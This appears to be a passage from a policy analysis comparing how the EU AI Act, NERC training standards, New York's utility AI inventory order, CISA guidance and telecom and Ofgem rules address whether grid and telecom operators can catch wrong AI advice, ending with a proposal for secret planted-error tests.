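The Act has stricter requirements for testing the AI itself. Providers must test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds set in advance. For critical infrastructure, however, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no outside approval.

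Article 14 may also require the provider to test the operators, depending on how regulators interpret "effectively". On a strict reading, a provider can't show that operators oversee the system effectively unless it has seen them catch an error. On a lenient reading, clear displays, good instructions and a stop button are enough. Companies have reason to prefer the lenient reading because it is much cheaper to meet.

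### What North American grid companies must prove about operators

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them. Companies must staff real-time control desks for the high-voltage grid with operators who hold a NERC certificate, which requires passing an exam. A certificate shows general competence, so a separate standard, PER-005, requires each company to train operators for its own real-time tasks. The company must verify that every operator can perform these tasks, and verify this again within six months of adding or changing one.

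PER-005's duty to recheck operators' ability when a task changes may apply when an AI tool changes how they work. If operators used to search for switching actions and now choose from a list, the company could reasonably treat that as a changed task. But PER-005 does not require the check to include cases where the tool gives wrong advice, or require operators to show they can still do the task without the tool.

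Another standard requires companies to monitor their alarm software and notify operators if it fails. An unnoticed failure of this kind contributed to the 2003 blackout. An AI assistant that silently stopped analysing new data could mislead operators in much the same way, but the standard covers only alarm software.

According to a commentary on Energy Central, NERC's cybersecurity standards neither allow nor forbid AI, because NERC wrote almost all of them before generative AI became important. They still restrict how companies use it. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) explains that any system with access to the grid's critical computers must meet strict rules on access, changes and vulnerabilities. These rules are hard to follow if a supplier updates its AI model every few weeks.

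### Who is responsible when the AI was wrong?

Mondaq's article, a legal analysis for power producers, leaves open whether a company faces the same penalties when AI causes a violation as when a person does. The company seems unlikely to escape responsibility altogether, because NERC's standards place duties on companies, not on software or its suppliers, and a company can violate them without intending to.

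The size of the penalty is more uncertain. NERC considers the company's past record, whether it had a compliance programme, whether it reported the problem itself and cooperated, and whether managers were involved in an intentional violation. A company that had tested its operators with the tool would probably fare better than one that had only the supplier's assurances. FERC may also investigate a power producer for electricity market manipulation if its AI bidding software causes a plant to withhold power during a shortage.

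In Australia, the telecom regulator is suing Optus' mobile business over the failed emergency calls, even though a contractor's engineer closed the gateway. The same reasoning would make it hard for a telecom company to blame an AI agent.

None of this protects an individual operator inside the company. An operator who rejects good advice may have to justify an expensive decision, while one who follows bad advice can blame the tool. If managers treat the first error more harshly than the second, operators will learn to accept the advice, whatever the written policy requires.

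### New York has asked for an inventory

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures. In the order, quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission warns that AI systems are prone to false answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and that such failures could harm the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure.

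New York's review of how utilities use AI is so far an inquiry without findings, though Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The commission intends to compare the companies' procedures with widely accepted frameworks for managing AI. Utilities will then report twice a year, and the commission will use these reports to decide what rules it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

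The order requires the utilities to report their use of AI but does not restrict what the AI may do. Its definition of AI is much broader than the EU's high-risk class and includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Under that definition, a New York utility would have to report a tool like GridOptions. Most publicly known uses are further from the control room, such as inspecting equipment, predicting outages and serving customers.

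Outside New York, Arizona's regulator had already asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, buying power and planning, Mondaq reports. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned their state's regulator to make utilities report their AI systems, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*. The report would have to describe the level of human oversight for each system, as WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) notes. That requirement is more relevant to operators, but a company could answer it with "human approval" and leave out how often anyone rejects the AI's advice.

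### What nine security agencies recommend

The most specific advice on operators is voluntary. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, so the advice fits a power grid's control systems well but applies less directly to the routers that carry telecom traffic.

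CISA and its partners want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". People remain responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use.

The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, or miss important information because the AI missed it. The agencies recommend training staff to keep those skills and to check AI output against other sources, such as separate voltage readings. They also recommend that companies plan how to bypass the AI and set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control.

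Companies should also know what share of the AI's alarms are false. Suppose a dangerous condition exists in 10 of 10,000 checks. An AI that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 raises about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. Although the AI is right about 99% of normal conditions, operators would soon learn that its alarms are usually false.

Some of the guidance is more optimistic than the evidence. It lists maintaining people's training as a benefit of keeping a person in the loop, but an operator who only approves proposals gets little practice finding solutions. It also recommends explanations to help people check the AI's output, although in several experiments explanations made people follow wrong advice more often. The agencies themselves consider it an open question whether current methods of explaining AI are good enough for operational technology.

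The guidance sets no minimum number of practice hours and no test of whether operators have kept their skills. It is not legally binding, but buyers can make parts of it binding by contract. For example, the agencies suggest requiring suppliers to report signs that their AI can give improper advice, and to let buyers switch off AI features.

### Telecom regulators and Ofgem

Telecom companies have binding duties that apply whether or not AI causes a failure. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers both telecom and energy, requires companies to manage risks to their networks and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These duties concern the security of the service and include little about how an engineer should supervise an AI agent. Neither the EU nor the United States certifies NOC engineers the way NERC certifies grid operators, so regulators have no existing exam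 or training standard to which they could add AI.

That gap matters more as agents take over repairs. A grid company that introduces AI must at least keep certified operators in its control room. A telecom company can reduce its night shift to one engineer who watches several agents, as long as it still meets its security and emergency-call duties.

In May 2025 Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector instead of making new rules. The guidance sets out good practice and leaves companies' existing licence conditions in place. Grid companies are therefore still responsible for a reliable supply, but the guidance does not require them to prove that operators can catch an AI's mistakes.

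### Do the rules demand evidence that oversight works?

The table compares what each set of rules requires of the people who use AI.

| Rules | Binding? | What the company or supplier must show | Test with wrong AI advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | yes, from December 2027 | people can oversee the system and are competent and trained | not explicitly |
| NERC training standard | yes | each operator can do the company's real-time tasks | no |
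| New York order | yes, but only to report | where the company uses AI, and under what policies | no |
| CISA guidance | no | nothing, but it recommends training staff to check AI output | no |

No rule in the table requires a company to show that its operators can recognise bad AI advice. NERC's standard comes closest to requiring evidence about people, because the company has to verify what each operator can do. The AI Act goes furthest towards requiring evidence about oversight, but it probably won't cover most advisory tools.

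Suppose two grid companies use the same tool, and both have certified operators, a course on automation bias, a written policy and a stop button. In a simulator, operators at the first company reject 27 of 29 wrong recommendations, while those at the second reject 14. Both companies could probably satisfy every rule in the table, and a regulator who read their policies would see no difference between them.

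New York's utilities already have to report every six months, so the state could fairly easily ask each company how many wrong recommendations it had planted in training and how many its operators had accepted. But having to report these figures would give companies a reason to plant errors that are easy to spot. To prevent this, the regulator, or several companies together, would have to choose the errors and keep them secret from the operators until the test.
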